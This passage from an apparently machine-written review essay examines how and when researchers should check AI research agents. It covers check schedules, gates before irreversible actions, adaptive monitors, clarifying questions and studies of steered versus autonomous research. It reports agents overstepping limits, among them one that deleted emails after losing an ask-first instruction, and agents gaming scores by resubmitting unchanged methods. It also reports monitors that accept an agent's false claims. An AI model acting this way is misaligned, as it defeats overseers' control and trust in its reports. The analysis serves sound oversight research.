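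Timing mattered more for the web pages. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 produced the best pages, while three late reviews produced pages that scored more than a point lower, at over twice the cost. But reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9, which are also spaced further apart as the run goes on, did worse than nearly evenly spaced reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8.

These results are weaker support for the principle than they look. The nearly even schedule also follows it, since its gaps of 2, 3 and 3 never shrink. Of the five schedules with reviews, only the one at 7, 8 and 9 breaks it. The experiments therefore show that leaving all reviews until late is a poor choice, but they can't show whether growing gaps are better than equal ones. The reviewer also knew the whole target at every review, whereas a researcher often remembers an unwritten rule only when she sees it broken.

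### Does research work fit the assumptions?

Luo and Ding leave tests on scientific work to future research, and several of their assumptions fit such work badly. Their gaps between checks grow because they assume the person rereads the whole draft at each review. In the data job, the researcher mostly reads what is new since her last check, so her total reading time is about 32 minutes however many checks she makes. Delaying the first check then doesn't make later checks longer, and the same calculation gives equal gaps, as the square-root rule does. Real projects fall somewhere between these two cases, since a result at hour fifteen may make her re-examine the filter she approved at hour two.

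The stages of a research project also differ in risk. An agent makes new choices in each paragraph it writes, but it makes its choices only once when it trains six models with the same settings.

The researcher's preferences also depend on what the agent has just found. If the first pair of models shows no difference, she may want a larger test or a different filter instead of the other four runs. The theory assumes that the work in between doesn't change what she wants from later stages. That assumption fits building a web page with a fixed design better than running an experiment.

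The objective also has no term for redoing work. Rewriting a paragraph takes almost no time, while correcting the training length in the data job takes thirteen and a half hours of new computing. A check is therefore worth more just before a long computation, wherever in the run that computation falls.

There are still other good reasons to check early. The agent knows least about the researcher's intent at the start, and in the CHI 2026 experiment, intermediate checks saved far more time when the error came early than when it came late.

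### Checking before the expensive step

A check is worth making before a step if

p × q × (cost of the work an error would spoil) > c

where p is the chance that the work now contains an error, q is the chance that the check catches it, and c is the cost of the check. When the agent in the data job is ready to launch the first training run, the remaining work costs $540. A $20 check pays for itself if there is at least a 3.7% chance of an error and she is sure to catch it, or a 7.4% chance if she catches half. An hour into the third training run, the agent has made no choices since the launch, so a new check has little to find unless the earlier one missed something.

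Suppose that of the 0.8 errors she expects over the whole job, 0.6 arise in the two and a half hours before the launch and 0.2 in the hour and a half after the last training run. If she sends the agent back to the last check whenever she finds an error, as in the square-root rule, the schedules compare like this:

| Checks after hour | Number of checks if nothing goes wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
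| 16 | 1 | $1,469 |
| 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8, 16 | 5 | $894 |
| 2.5, 16 | 2 | $903 |
| 2.5, 14.5, 16 | 3 | $816 |

Two well-timed checks do about as well as five evenly spaced ones, and three do better. This advantage depends on knowing when errors arise. If errors were spread evenly over the sixteen hours, the three-check schedule would cost $1,133 and the five-check schedule $868. Crashes and stalled jobs do happen during training, but automatic rules can catch most of them.

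Several points in a machine-learning project have this combination of a cheap check and an expensive next step.

A one-page plan takes about five minutes to read, and all sixteen hours of work depend on it. Plans often leave out settings such as the length of training, so the researcher would learn more by asking the agent to list what stays the same between the two sets of models.

**The first small test run.** Before the real launch, the agent can train one model on each text for a few minutes and print the settings it will use for the full runs. If the filter removes a fifth of the text, the printout shows 10 billion tokens for one model and 8 billion for the other. She can then spot the mismatch without having to remember her group's rule. The test run reduces the effort of checking and raises q.

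**The launch of a large job.** The launch is the last moment when correcting a wrong setting takes only the time needed to change it. If the researcher reads the test results then, one check covers both the tests and the launch.

**A surprising change in the metric is worth checking.** If the agent trains and evaluates one pair of models first, she has a result after about seven hours, with about nine hours of work left. Removing near-duplicates might change the score by a point or two. A change of ten points in either direction more likely means something is wrong with the training or the evaluation. She should write down the range she expects before the run starts, because afterwards she will be more inclined to question a bad surprise than a good one.

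**The choice of what to report.** The last half hour of the job costs only $20 to run, but her group may spend about $2,000 on three more runs based on the conclusion. At this point she needs the full list of evaluations the agent ran and any data it left out, since the report may mention only some of them.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of choices that deserve a person's attention even when they are reasonable. An agent that changes an evaluation criterion can change a study's conclusion, and one that drops incomplete records changes which population the analysis describes. The paper's benchmark for software projects includes 500 changes to program behavior, such as scoring answers by similar meaning when the documentation requires an exact match. The projects' existing tests passed with each change, so passing tests are no reason to skip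 a check.

They also took 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to a decision the agent had made. Eight models read each session up to the objection and had to identify the decision and the evidence for it. No model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure. At present, then, naming decision points in advance is more dependable than having a second model look for them.

### Systems with checks at decision points

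One of the earlier systems of this kind is Cocoa, a document editor for researchers that dates from 2024 and runs on GPT-4o. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the agent proposes a plan as a list of steps inside the researcher's own project notes. She can rewrite, add or delete steps and assign each one to herself or the agent. She can run the whole plan at once or one step at a time, and correct a step's output before the next step uses it. If a result changes her mind, she can edit the rest of the plan. Being able to revise the plan during a run suits research better than approving a fixed plan at the start.

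Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and an ordinary chat window with the same agent for another. They rated how easily they could steer the system towards something helpful, giving Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 and the chat window 3 (p = 0.005). Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the output did not differ significantly. People spent about a third of the session reading output with Cocoa, compared with more than half with chat, and they spent a larger share of the session correcting the agent's work with Cocoa.

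They left most of the plan alone, editing 28 of its 86 steps. Several ran it one step at a time to check the agent's list of papers before it summarized them, because an error there would have wasted the later steps. Others preferred to run every step and correct the results afterwards, so the agent could keep working while they read. Both choices make sense by the formula above, because a step in Cocoa is easy to repeat.

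Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, often the last ones, which involved the project's main idea or a paper's argument. The two studies show that people find such control points usable and feel more in charge, but not that their research improves. Cocoa's agent also couldn't run code, so its users never faced an expensive launch.

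*HLER*, short for Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research (Zhu and Wang, 2026), has fewer checks and automates much more. Its chain of agents inspects a data set, proposes research questions, runs the statistics, writes a paper and reviews it. The researcher steps in at two points, first to pick one of the proposed questions or ask for new ones, and then to decide whether the finished paper is good enough to publish.

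The system ran 14 times on three data sets and produced a complete paper in 12 of those runs. A run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost about $0.80 to $1.50 in model usage. Of the questions the system proposed, 87% were feasible with the data at hand, compared with 41% when the same model knew only the data set's name and the general topic. That gain came from showing the agent the data first, not from the gates. The reviewing agent's average score for the papers rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 with revision, but the same model wrote and scored them. Every run used the gates, so the experiment can't show what they contribute.

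At the first gate, a person picks from a short list of questions, which takes a few minutes and determines everything that follows. But a wasted run costs little at these prices, so this gate mainly saves the time someone would spend reading a pointless paper. The weakest part of the first drafts was the argument that the statistics identified a real cause, which scored 4.1 out of 10 on average. That argument depends on the statistical design, which the agent chooses between the two gates. A third gate after that choice, before the agent estimates anything, would let an economist object to the design without having seen whether the result is attractive.

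Zhu and Wang warn that cheap runs make selective reporting easy. Their system proposed 69 feasible questions. If none of them had a real effect behind it, three or four would still be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and a researcher who published only those would be publishing false positives. The system logs every question it proposes, including those nobody chose, so someone at the second gate can see how many there were. The researcher still has to correct for the number of tests.

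### Actions that cannot be undone

Some errors can't be fixed by redoing the work, such as deleting the only copy of a data set. Tuning a method against a held-out test set is another, because nobody can make the test questions unseen again.

Suppose a data set would cost $50,000 to collect again and a check before any deletion costs $20. If the check always catches a mistake, it pays for itself as long as more than one deletion in 2,500 would be wrong. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can run about three times as long between ordinary checks, but the deletion check may still be worth making. A researcher also can't easily establish that her agent is reliable enough to skip it, because she would need to see about 7,500 correct deletions in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 2,500 is wrong. In practice, she should check before the agent deletes data this expensive to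 replace, whatever error rate she has observed in other work.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* extends the rule to actions that affect third parties, who have had no say in how much risk to accept. It adds that a review at the end of the run is especially weak for these actions, because a short final summary can hide the moment when the agent took the decisive step. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), the company paused internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks after it took unwanted actions, and later restored limited access with new safeguards.

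Instructing an agent to ask first is a fragile safeguard, because the agent may lose the instruction when the software summarizes its history, as the one that deleted ten emails did. *Agent-Native Applications* suggests listing the actions that need review in the application's specification, so that the software stops the agent before it takes them. On a smaller scale, the researcher can withhold the password for the public repository and give the agent read-only access to the original data.

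The list of actions that need approval should be short, since people who approve requests all day stop reading them. A researcher can shorten it by making actions reversible. If the agent works on a copy of the data, moves unwanted files to a folder that empties after a month and saves its emails as drafts, she can leave most of its overnight work to review in the morning.

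## Can the agent or a monitor decide when to call the researcher?

A researcher who schedules her checks in advance has to guess where a run will go wrong. Instead, she could leave the agent alone until a monitor reading its work flags a possible problem or the agent stops to ask a question. If these signals were reliable, a run that was going well would take none of her time.

### A monitor that sets its own schedule

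*Cadence* tests a monitor that checks on a run more often when it is going badly. The agents try to fix bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 issues in Python projects, and tests determine whether each fix works.

In the preliminary study, advice at fixed intervals helped most on tasks the agent had failed alone. It solved 37 of those 155 tasks with advice every 3 steps and 22 with advice every 15. On the 145 tasks it had already solved, it succeeded at least 88.28% of the time at every interval, and the least frequent advice used a third fewer tokens than the most frequent. Luck explains part of these figures, because an agent sometimes succeeds when it repeats a task it failed before. But luck should help about equally at every interval, so it is less likely to explain the gap between 37 and 22.

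Fixed rules were no better at choosing when to step in. LivePlan, a monitor tested in the same study, intervenes when the agent's actions match a known bad pattern, such as a loop. The agent failed 152 tasks under LivePlan, and no rule fired in 35 of them. In those 35, the agent had changed the wrong code, written a faulty fix or repaired only part of the bug.

The adaptive monitor works like this:

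1. It first inspects the run at step 5. It reads the task, what the agent has done since the last inspection, and the step the agent proposes to take next.
2. If the run is on track or has only minor lapses, the step goes ahead. The monitor adds some advice for later, and the interval grows by 2 steps, up to a maximum of 20.
3. If the agent is stuck, repeating a failed approach or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the proposed step before it runs. The agent writes a new step with the monitor's correction in view, and the interval goes back to 5.

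The monitor therefore inspects a healthy run at steps 5, 12, 21 and 32. If it discards step 12, it inspects the run again at step 17.

The main experiment used two agent programs, mini-swe-agent and Moatless, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.2 was the monitor. Token counts include the tokens the monitor used.

| Monitor | Solved, mini-swe-agent | Tokens per task | Solved, Moatless | Tokens per task |
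|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.00% | 1.42M | 24.00% | 0.32M |
| Advice every 5 steps | 34.00% | 1.75M | 30.67% | 0.39M |
| LivePlan | 26.67% | 1.47M | 35.33% | 0.51M |
| Adaptive | 42.33% | 1.03M | 39.67% | 0.48M |

The adaptive monitor solved the most tasks with both programs, though its lead over LivePlan on Moatless could be due to chance (p = 0.12). With mini-swe-agent, it also used fewer tokens overall because the runs finished in fewer steps.

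### What the timing contributes

Much of the improvement came from letting the monitor discard a bad step. When the monitor could do this but inspected at a fixed interval of 5 steps, mini-swe-agent solved 42.00% of the tasks, almost exactly as many as with the adaptive schedule. When the monitor could only give advice at the same interval, the agent solved 34.00%. With inspections every 3 steps and the ability to discard, it solved 45.67%, but that small lead over the adaptive schedule could also be chance (p = 0.24).

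The adaptive schedule needed 5.9 inspections per task to reach that result, against 8.0 for a fixed interval of 5 and 12.5 for a fixed interval of 3. A fixed interval of 7 used 5.1 but solved only 33.33% of tasks. An extra inspection by a model uses some tokens, so a team with a generous budget may as well inspect every 3 steps. If a person does the checking at $20 a time, the adaptive schedule would save about $42 a task over a fixed interval of 5. It might therefore suit human inspectors better than models, but nobody has tested it with people.

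The adaptive monitor helped a stronger agent, GPT-5-mini, less. Adding it raised the agent from 48.33% to 53.00% and used more tokens than running the agent alone. *Cadence* attributes the smaller gain partly to shorter runs, which left fewer chances to step in. Another likely reason is that GPT-5.2 had a bigger advantage over Gemini 2.5 Flash than over GPT-5-mini. A researcher who already runs the strongest model she can get has no stronger model to supervise it.

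Two experts also examined 284 failed runs, leaving out those that ran out of steps. In 57.7% of them, the monitor had not given correct guidance in time. It misdiagnosed the cause in 76 runs and found the cause but gave poor advice in 65. The other 23 runs ended before the first inspection. In another 112 runs, the advice was good but the agent carried out only part of it.

Bug fixing suits a monitor because the issue describes what is wrong, and the monitor can compare each proposed fix with that description. In the data job, the instructions contained nothing a monitor could check the training length against.

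### When an alarm is worth answering

The monitor in these experiments corrects the agent without calling a person. A monitor that calls the researcher has to raise fewer false alarms, because the researcher has to do a full check for each one.

Suppose a monitor inspects the sixteen-hour job every half hour. It catches 60% of errors at the next inspection, never catches the rest, and raises a false alarm at 5% of its inspections. As before, the job costs $40 an hour to run, each check costs $20, and the researcher expects 0.8 errors and resumes from just before each error. A caught error wastes about fifteen minutes of work and a missed one about eight hours, so the job takes 18.7 hours on average and costs about $747 to run. The monitor calls her 2.3 times on average, and about one call in five concerns a real error. Those calls and the final review bring the total to about $820, not counting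 the monitor's own tokens.

End review alone costs $932, and four evenly spaced checks that miss nothing cost $800. Even this fairly good monitor costs slightly more than the four checks, though it takes less of her attention. If it raised a false alarm at 20% of inspections, it would call her about eight times and the total would rise to $932, the same as end review alone. A monitor's false alarms therefore matter as well as the errors it catches.

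### What agents stop to ask about

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code stops during interactive sessions and why people interrupt it. The sample covered 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
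| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
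| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But it warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops.

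The two halves of the table suggest that such questions leave out what the agent hasn't noticed. Claude Code stopped most often to present a choice it had noticed, while people interrupted most often to supply something it lacked. The data agent never presented training length as a choice because it didn't realize there was one to make.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It uses 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two conflicting instructions. The agent had to fill every gap to complete a task, and it had a tool for asking a simulated colleague. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that targeted a gap.

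On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps in the information it was given. The models solved 67% to 85% of these tasks within three attempts when they had complete information, but 1% to 9% when some was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it found 61.2% of the gaps and solved 39.3% of the tasks, compared with 90.7% when nothing was missing. About half of its questions there were not about any gap.

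Asking every question at the start wouldn't have solved this. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Most gaps become visible only during the work. In the data job, for example, the choice between equal passes and equal tokens arises only when a filter makes one text shorter than the other.

Newer models still ask poorly aimed questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) had agents operate a computer for simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question more than 5% of the time. Across all the models, 24% of 609 questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated. Even well-aimed questions didn't always get useful answers, because the simulated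 users often added details that weren't part of the task.

Instructions made a large difference, though. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked 78% of the time when the user wanted to review first and 16% of the time when the user told them to act. Most of those questions were only requests for confirmation, but a researcher who wants to hear from her agent should tell it to ask.

Training can help as well. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking well-aimed questions. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work.

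### Asking before the answer is needed

An agent can keep working after it asks the researcher a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search existing records for the answer or do work that doesn't need it. It can also send the researcher a question, which waits until she is free. If a search finds the answer first, the agent withdraws the question.

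Suppose the answer is in the records with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p and α both at one half, the first search has a 25% chance of finding the answer. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so after enough failures the agent should ask the researcher.

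An agent can be better off asking a question while it still has work that doesn't depend on the answer, because the reply can arrive during that work. In the data job, the agent could ask the researcher at a quarter past five how long to train each model, then spend the next two and a quarter hours writing and running the filter. If she replies before half past seven, no running time is lost. If the agent waits until launch to ask, the GPU sits idle until she replies.

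Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows what it is missing and that every answer is correct. The benchmarks above suggest that agents often don't know what they are missing. Wang and colleagues' model is still useful when an agent does notice a gap, and a researcher can apply it with one line of instructions telling the agent to send questions early and keep working.

### Gates that continue without an answer

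A gate is a point where the agent pauses for a person's decision. Arbor, a research agent that develops its ideas as a tree, lets the researcher choose which gates to use. According to Arbor's *Interaction Modes (Human-in-the-Loop)*, the default mode never pauses. In direction mode, the agent asks where to explore next at key junctions. In review mode, it asks the researcher to approve or edit ideas before it runs them. Collaborative mode does both.

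Another setting lets the agent continue if nobody answers a gate within a time limit. A researcher can launch a run in review mode at five in the afternoon, approve the first ideas from home and go to bed without leaving the GPU idle all night. In any mode, she can send guidance into the run, pause it after the current step, or ask questions of a separate assistant that can read the run but not change it.

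Arbor also includes skills that tell coding assistants to ask for clarification before a run if the target, metric, data, permissions or budget are unclear. A fixed list like this can prompt a researcher to state something she takes for granted. A question about budget might have led her to mention token counts, but the agent has to recognise that the budget is unclear before it asks.

How long an agent should wait at a gate depends on how much the check is likely to save. When the data agent is ready to launch its first training run, $540 of work remains. If there is a 10% chance that the settings are wrong and the researcher would certainly catch the mistake, her answer saves $54 on average, or $34 after the $20 cost of the check. Idle time costs $40 an hour, so the agent shouldn't wait more than 51 minutes. With a 40% chance of a mistake, it could wait nearly five hours. A gate before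 an action that nobody can undo should have no time limit.

### Can agents recognise the decisions that matter?

A research agent that could tell when its project had reached a turning point would know when to call someone. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests the simpler skill of recognising the better of two plans at such a point. Over about six months, senior researchers ran agents on 26 projects in fields from robotics to biological imaging, and often corrected the agents' plans. The benchmark uses 248 of those corrections. For each one, a model reads the project's files as they stood before the correction and chooses between the agent's original plan and the corrected one, without knowing which is which.

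Guessing would score 50%. These are the scores at medium reasoning effort, with the project files and with only the two plans:

| Who chose | With project files | Plans only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| Researchers new to the project | 73.4% | not tested |

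The human scores come from thirteen doctoral students and postdocs, who could use an AI assistant to help read the files. They still chose the rejected plan about a quarter of the time, so these decisions were hard for people too.

The low scores overstate how badly models judge research in general. Sun and colleagues kept mainly cases on which the models' answers varied, and they say that the scores don't measure accuracy on ordinary research decisions. Every case also comes from a moment when the senior researcher objected to a plan, so the benchmark can show how often models miss errors but not how often they would object to a good plan.

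Asking a model to think again helped only a little. Sun and colleagues told each model twice to reconsider, without saying whether its answer was right. The models corrected 422 wrong answers and abandoned 302 right ones the first time, then corrected 264 and abandoned 305 the second time. A researcher who asks her agent whether it is sure will often get a different answer, which will be worse almost as often as it is better.

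Good habits may be easier to get from agents than good judgement. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, used a method from epidemiology to follow 106 agents, built on nine models, through 20 data-analysis tasks each. They recorded whether each agent looked at the data before deciding how to analyse it, for example by checking that the units made sense. Agents gave a wrong answer or none in 30% of the 2,120 attempts.

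Agents that had looked at the data more often in earlier tasks did better on the next one. For each increase of one standard deviation in this habit, the odds of a wrong or missing answer were 0.82 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.98), which is about a 26% chance compared with 30%. Jiang and Colditz compared agents running the same model on the same task, but they observed the habit and didn't assign it, so something else might make an agent both careful and accurate.

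Agents also looked at the data first less often as they went on, in 83% of the first ten tasks and 68% of the last ten. Wrong answers didn't become more common, but every agent did the tasks in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier. A researcher who sees her agent inspect the data carefully in the first hour can't assume it will do so in the twelfth.

### When the monitor believes the same thing

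A case in the *Sci∏vot* benchmark shows how a mistake can spread from an agent's notes to whoever reads them. A small language model scored zero on three groups of coding problems. The agent wrote in its notes that earlier checks had ruled out a fault in the evaluation, so it planned to switch to a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small model. A later audit found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text, and regrading recovered 70 correct answers out of 480. When Claude Opus 5 read the project files, it accepted the claim in the notes and chose the larger model.

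In the other case, an agent was fitting a cloth simulator to recorded motion. It had set four of the six parameters to zero in every earlier run, and its best results kept landing at the edge of the range it was searching. It proposed searching the remaining two parameters more finely. Claude Opus 5 agreed and described the zeros as a "human-authorized restriction", although the agent had chosen them itself.

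Every model scored higher when it saw only the two plans than when it could also read the files, although for GPT-6 Astra the difference could be due to chance. The files contain the evidence against a mistaken plan, but they also contain the agent's explanation of why the plan is right. A monitor that reads an agent's log sees both too.

A monitor from another company may also make the same mistake as the agent. In 49 of the 248 cases, all five models, from three companies, preferred the rejected plan whichever came first. If one of those models had been running the project and another monitoring it, the monitor would probably have approved that plan.

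The same happens with the agent's own questions, since it doesn't ask about things it believes it already knows. In the data job, the agent took one pass over each text to be normal practice. A monitor with the same half page of instructions would have thought so too, whether it checked every three steps or every fifteen. The 60% catch rate in the calculation above is an average, and for errors like this one the rate may be close to zero.

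A monitor has a better chance if it has information the agent lacks. It could read the code and raw results without the agent's notes, which might have exposed the faulty scoring program. It could also compare each new run's settings with those from the group's earlier projects and report the differences before launch. The configuration files of every past comparison would show her group's unwritten rule about equal token counts.

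## Does steering produce better research than leaving the agent alone?

A run can finish without an error and still produce weak research, because the agent chose a dull question or stopped at its first idea. Only a few experiments compare the quality of steered and unsupervised work, and none of them had the same researcher tackle one question both ways with equal compute. In existing studies, agents working alone did well when a program could score the result, and poorly when someone had to judge what was worth finding out.

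### Five minutes of steering after fifty experiments

The most direct comparison is Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* (May 2026). Prolific recruits people for online studies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human judgement matters.

Claude Opus 4.7 ran Karpathy's autoresearch loop alone for about eight hours and 50 experiments, five of which failed before the agent started. The task was to train SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to favour the better answer in each pair, as judged by GPT-4. The loop scored each model by how often its preferences matched GPT-4's on pairs kept out of training. The untrained model scores 0.500 by definition, and the best recipe the loop settled on scored 0.492. One experiment reached 0.508, but the agent couldn't reproduce that result.

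After ten experiments, the agent had noted that it should try LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It did not try LoRA in the next 40 experiments.

A researcher then opened an ordinary session with the same model, gave it the results and asked it to take stock and propose something new. Within minutes, Claude suggested LoRA, combined with training only on pairs where one answer was clearly better. It wrote the code, ran the training and then proposed a larger version. The researcher spent about five minutes on all this. Afterwards, 305 people made 1,507 comparisons between answers from the different models, without knowing which model had written which:

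| Recipe | Score on held-out pairs | How often people preferred it to the untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A: default settings | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2–61.0) |
| B: the loop's best | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2–60.8) |
| C: LoRA and clearer pairs | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6–74.2) |
| D: as C, with more added weights | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9–67.9) |

Prolific cautions that this was one run with one small model and one data set, and that it didn't test which part of the request mattered. The comparison is also uneven, because the five-minute session built on fifty experiments that had taken eight hours of computing, and the loop got no extra turns to match. The session also gave Claude a fresh context, which can break a habit without any human insight, as it briefly did for one of the agents that were farming a noisy grader. A program could have sent the same generic request every ten experiments,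 which Prolific suggests trying. Although the experiment is good evidence that stepping back helped, it only weakly supports the idea that a person had to ask for it.

Prolific also compared the loop's scores with people's overall ranking of the four recipes and found a rank correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence of agreement, because with only four recipes a random order would do at least as well one time in six. People ranked C first overall, although D had the higher score, and a direct comparison between the two was too close to call. Prolific, which sells human evaluations, recommends a small one to choose between candidates this close.

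### A stand-in for one researcher's taste

Prolific's researcher stepped in once, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested steering throughout a project, with a program instead of a person. They ran their robot-navigation loop twice, each time over eleven lines of work. In one run, the agents consulted kkanbu, a program that stores one researcher's views on what is worth knowing and answers questions as that researcher might. They asked it what to look up, which experiment to run next, what to examine in the results and which open question to take up afterwards. In the other run, the same agents made these decisions from the instructions both runs shared.

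The score was the robot's success rate at reaching its goal, weighted towards dense obstacles. The best controller trained without kkanbu scored 90.96, and the best one trained with it scored 88.48. The version with kkanbu got the highest overall score, 92.43, by adding a filter that slows the robot when it is about to hit something. The filter raised an already trained controller's score by 4.89 points. Part of that gain may be luck, because Zhang and colleagues picked the best of five filter settings using the same obstacle densities as the final score.

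The agents developed the best controller without direction. After two experiments failed, they traced the failures to the example data. The expert program that the robot learned from never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded frames, so the robot could not learn to sidestep. The agents recorded new examples with sidestepping and retrained the same network on them.

In the version without kkanbu, the agents reached the same diagnosis separately in seven lines of work before acting on it in one. With kkanbu, a lesson from one line of work reached another within a day. Kkanbu also sent the agents in directions they didn't take alone. Five of its experiments changed how a finished controller behaves while it is running, and none of the 34 experiments without kkanbu did.

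Kkanbu therefore changed where the agents looked but had no clear effect on their scores. Its predictions weren't right more often, and its own bold proposals led to the most expensive failures. Zhang and colleagues note that a different researcher operated each version, so some of the differences may come from the operators. The shared instructions also already contained much of the same taste. Kkanbu draws only on a researcher's stated views, so it can't supply the preferences she discovers on seeing a result.

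### Papers with more human work in them

The claim that research quality falls when people withdraw often rests on data from Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference at which AI systems were the first authors of the papers. Human co-authors reported how much of the work the AI had done at each of four stages, from hypothesis to writing. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), papers in which AI did at least 95% of every stage made up 23.3% of the 253 complete submissions but only 14.9% of the accepted papers.

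Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite this as a controlled study in which quality declined under full automation. But it was not controlled, because the people submitting papers chose and reported their own level of involvement. More careful people may both involve themselves more and submit better papers.

The numbers are also small. Only about seven of the 48 accepted papers were fully automated. If automation made no difference to acceptance, we would expect about eleven, and chance would produce seven or fewer roughly one time in ten. Papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage, but not nearly all of it, did about as well as the rest, making up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

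An earlier system, Agent Laboratory (January 2025), provides more direct evidence for steering. It reviews literature, runs experiments and writes a report, and it can pause between stages for a person's comments. Its developers reported that feedback at each stage improved the quality of the research. Agents then often needed help with coding and debugging, which newer agents do on their own, so at least some of that benefit has probably gone.

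### Tasks where agents did well alone

The best evidence for leaving agents alone comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

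A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement it achieves, so raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 scores one half. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. Because the geometric mean multiplies the shares, a method that achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero overall. The system also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

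For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 attempts in which agents had cheated, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. At Anthropic's rate of $4 an hour for each agent, five agents would cost about $128 in model time, while one researcher would cost up to $1,200 for eight hours at $150 an hour. This comparison leaves out GPU time and the human work of choosing and testing the benchmarks.

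Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Their other experiment is more relevant to steering. They started 30 new runs from a human idea and 30 from whatever direction the agents chose. The agents given a human idea had to try it faithfully first, and could then improve it or drop it. The runs that started from a human idea did no better than the runs where the agents chose.

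This is the closest thing to a controlled test of human direction, but the direction came only once, at the start, from someone who never saw a result. It is therefore weak evidence about steering by a researcher who follows a run and responds to the results. The set of benchmarks that people contributed mattered more than their direction. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over to others.

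Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim for autonomy in *ScientistTwo*. Their Google system starts from a published machine-learning paper, looks for its limitations, tests new ideas and writes its own paper. It beat the published result on 86 of 107 problems, by 25.2% on average. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that scores papers, rated the system's papers higher than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences.

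In each case, people had already found a worthwhile question, a way to measure progress and a result to beat. The system also tries many ideas and keeps those that beat the published result, so some of its gains may come from picking lucky scores. Nam and colleagues report no runs in which a researcher steered the same system, so we can't tell whether steering would have helped.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) also leaves the question to the agent. The person only approves instructions and hands them to a managing agent, Claude Opus 5.5, which launches a research agent running GPT-6.1 Sol. The research agent has 12 hours to choose a question and write a draft. Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 then reruns the study from its records and reviews it, and the research agent has two hours to respond. All five runs did their computing on a laptop and produced a complete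 paper. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the level of a conference workshop, which usually has a lower bar than the main conference.

Fujimura reports all five runs, which avoids showing only the successes, although he decided to count the pilot run after seeing three of the later results. Nobody gave research advice during these runs, but a person had already steered the agent by revising its instructions between 13 development runs. Small changes to the instructions had large effects. After one revision removed the restriction to computer science and suggested looking at societal problems, 14 of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned such problems, compared with none in the previous run.

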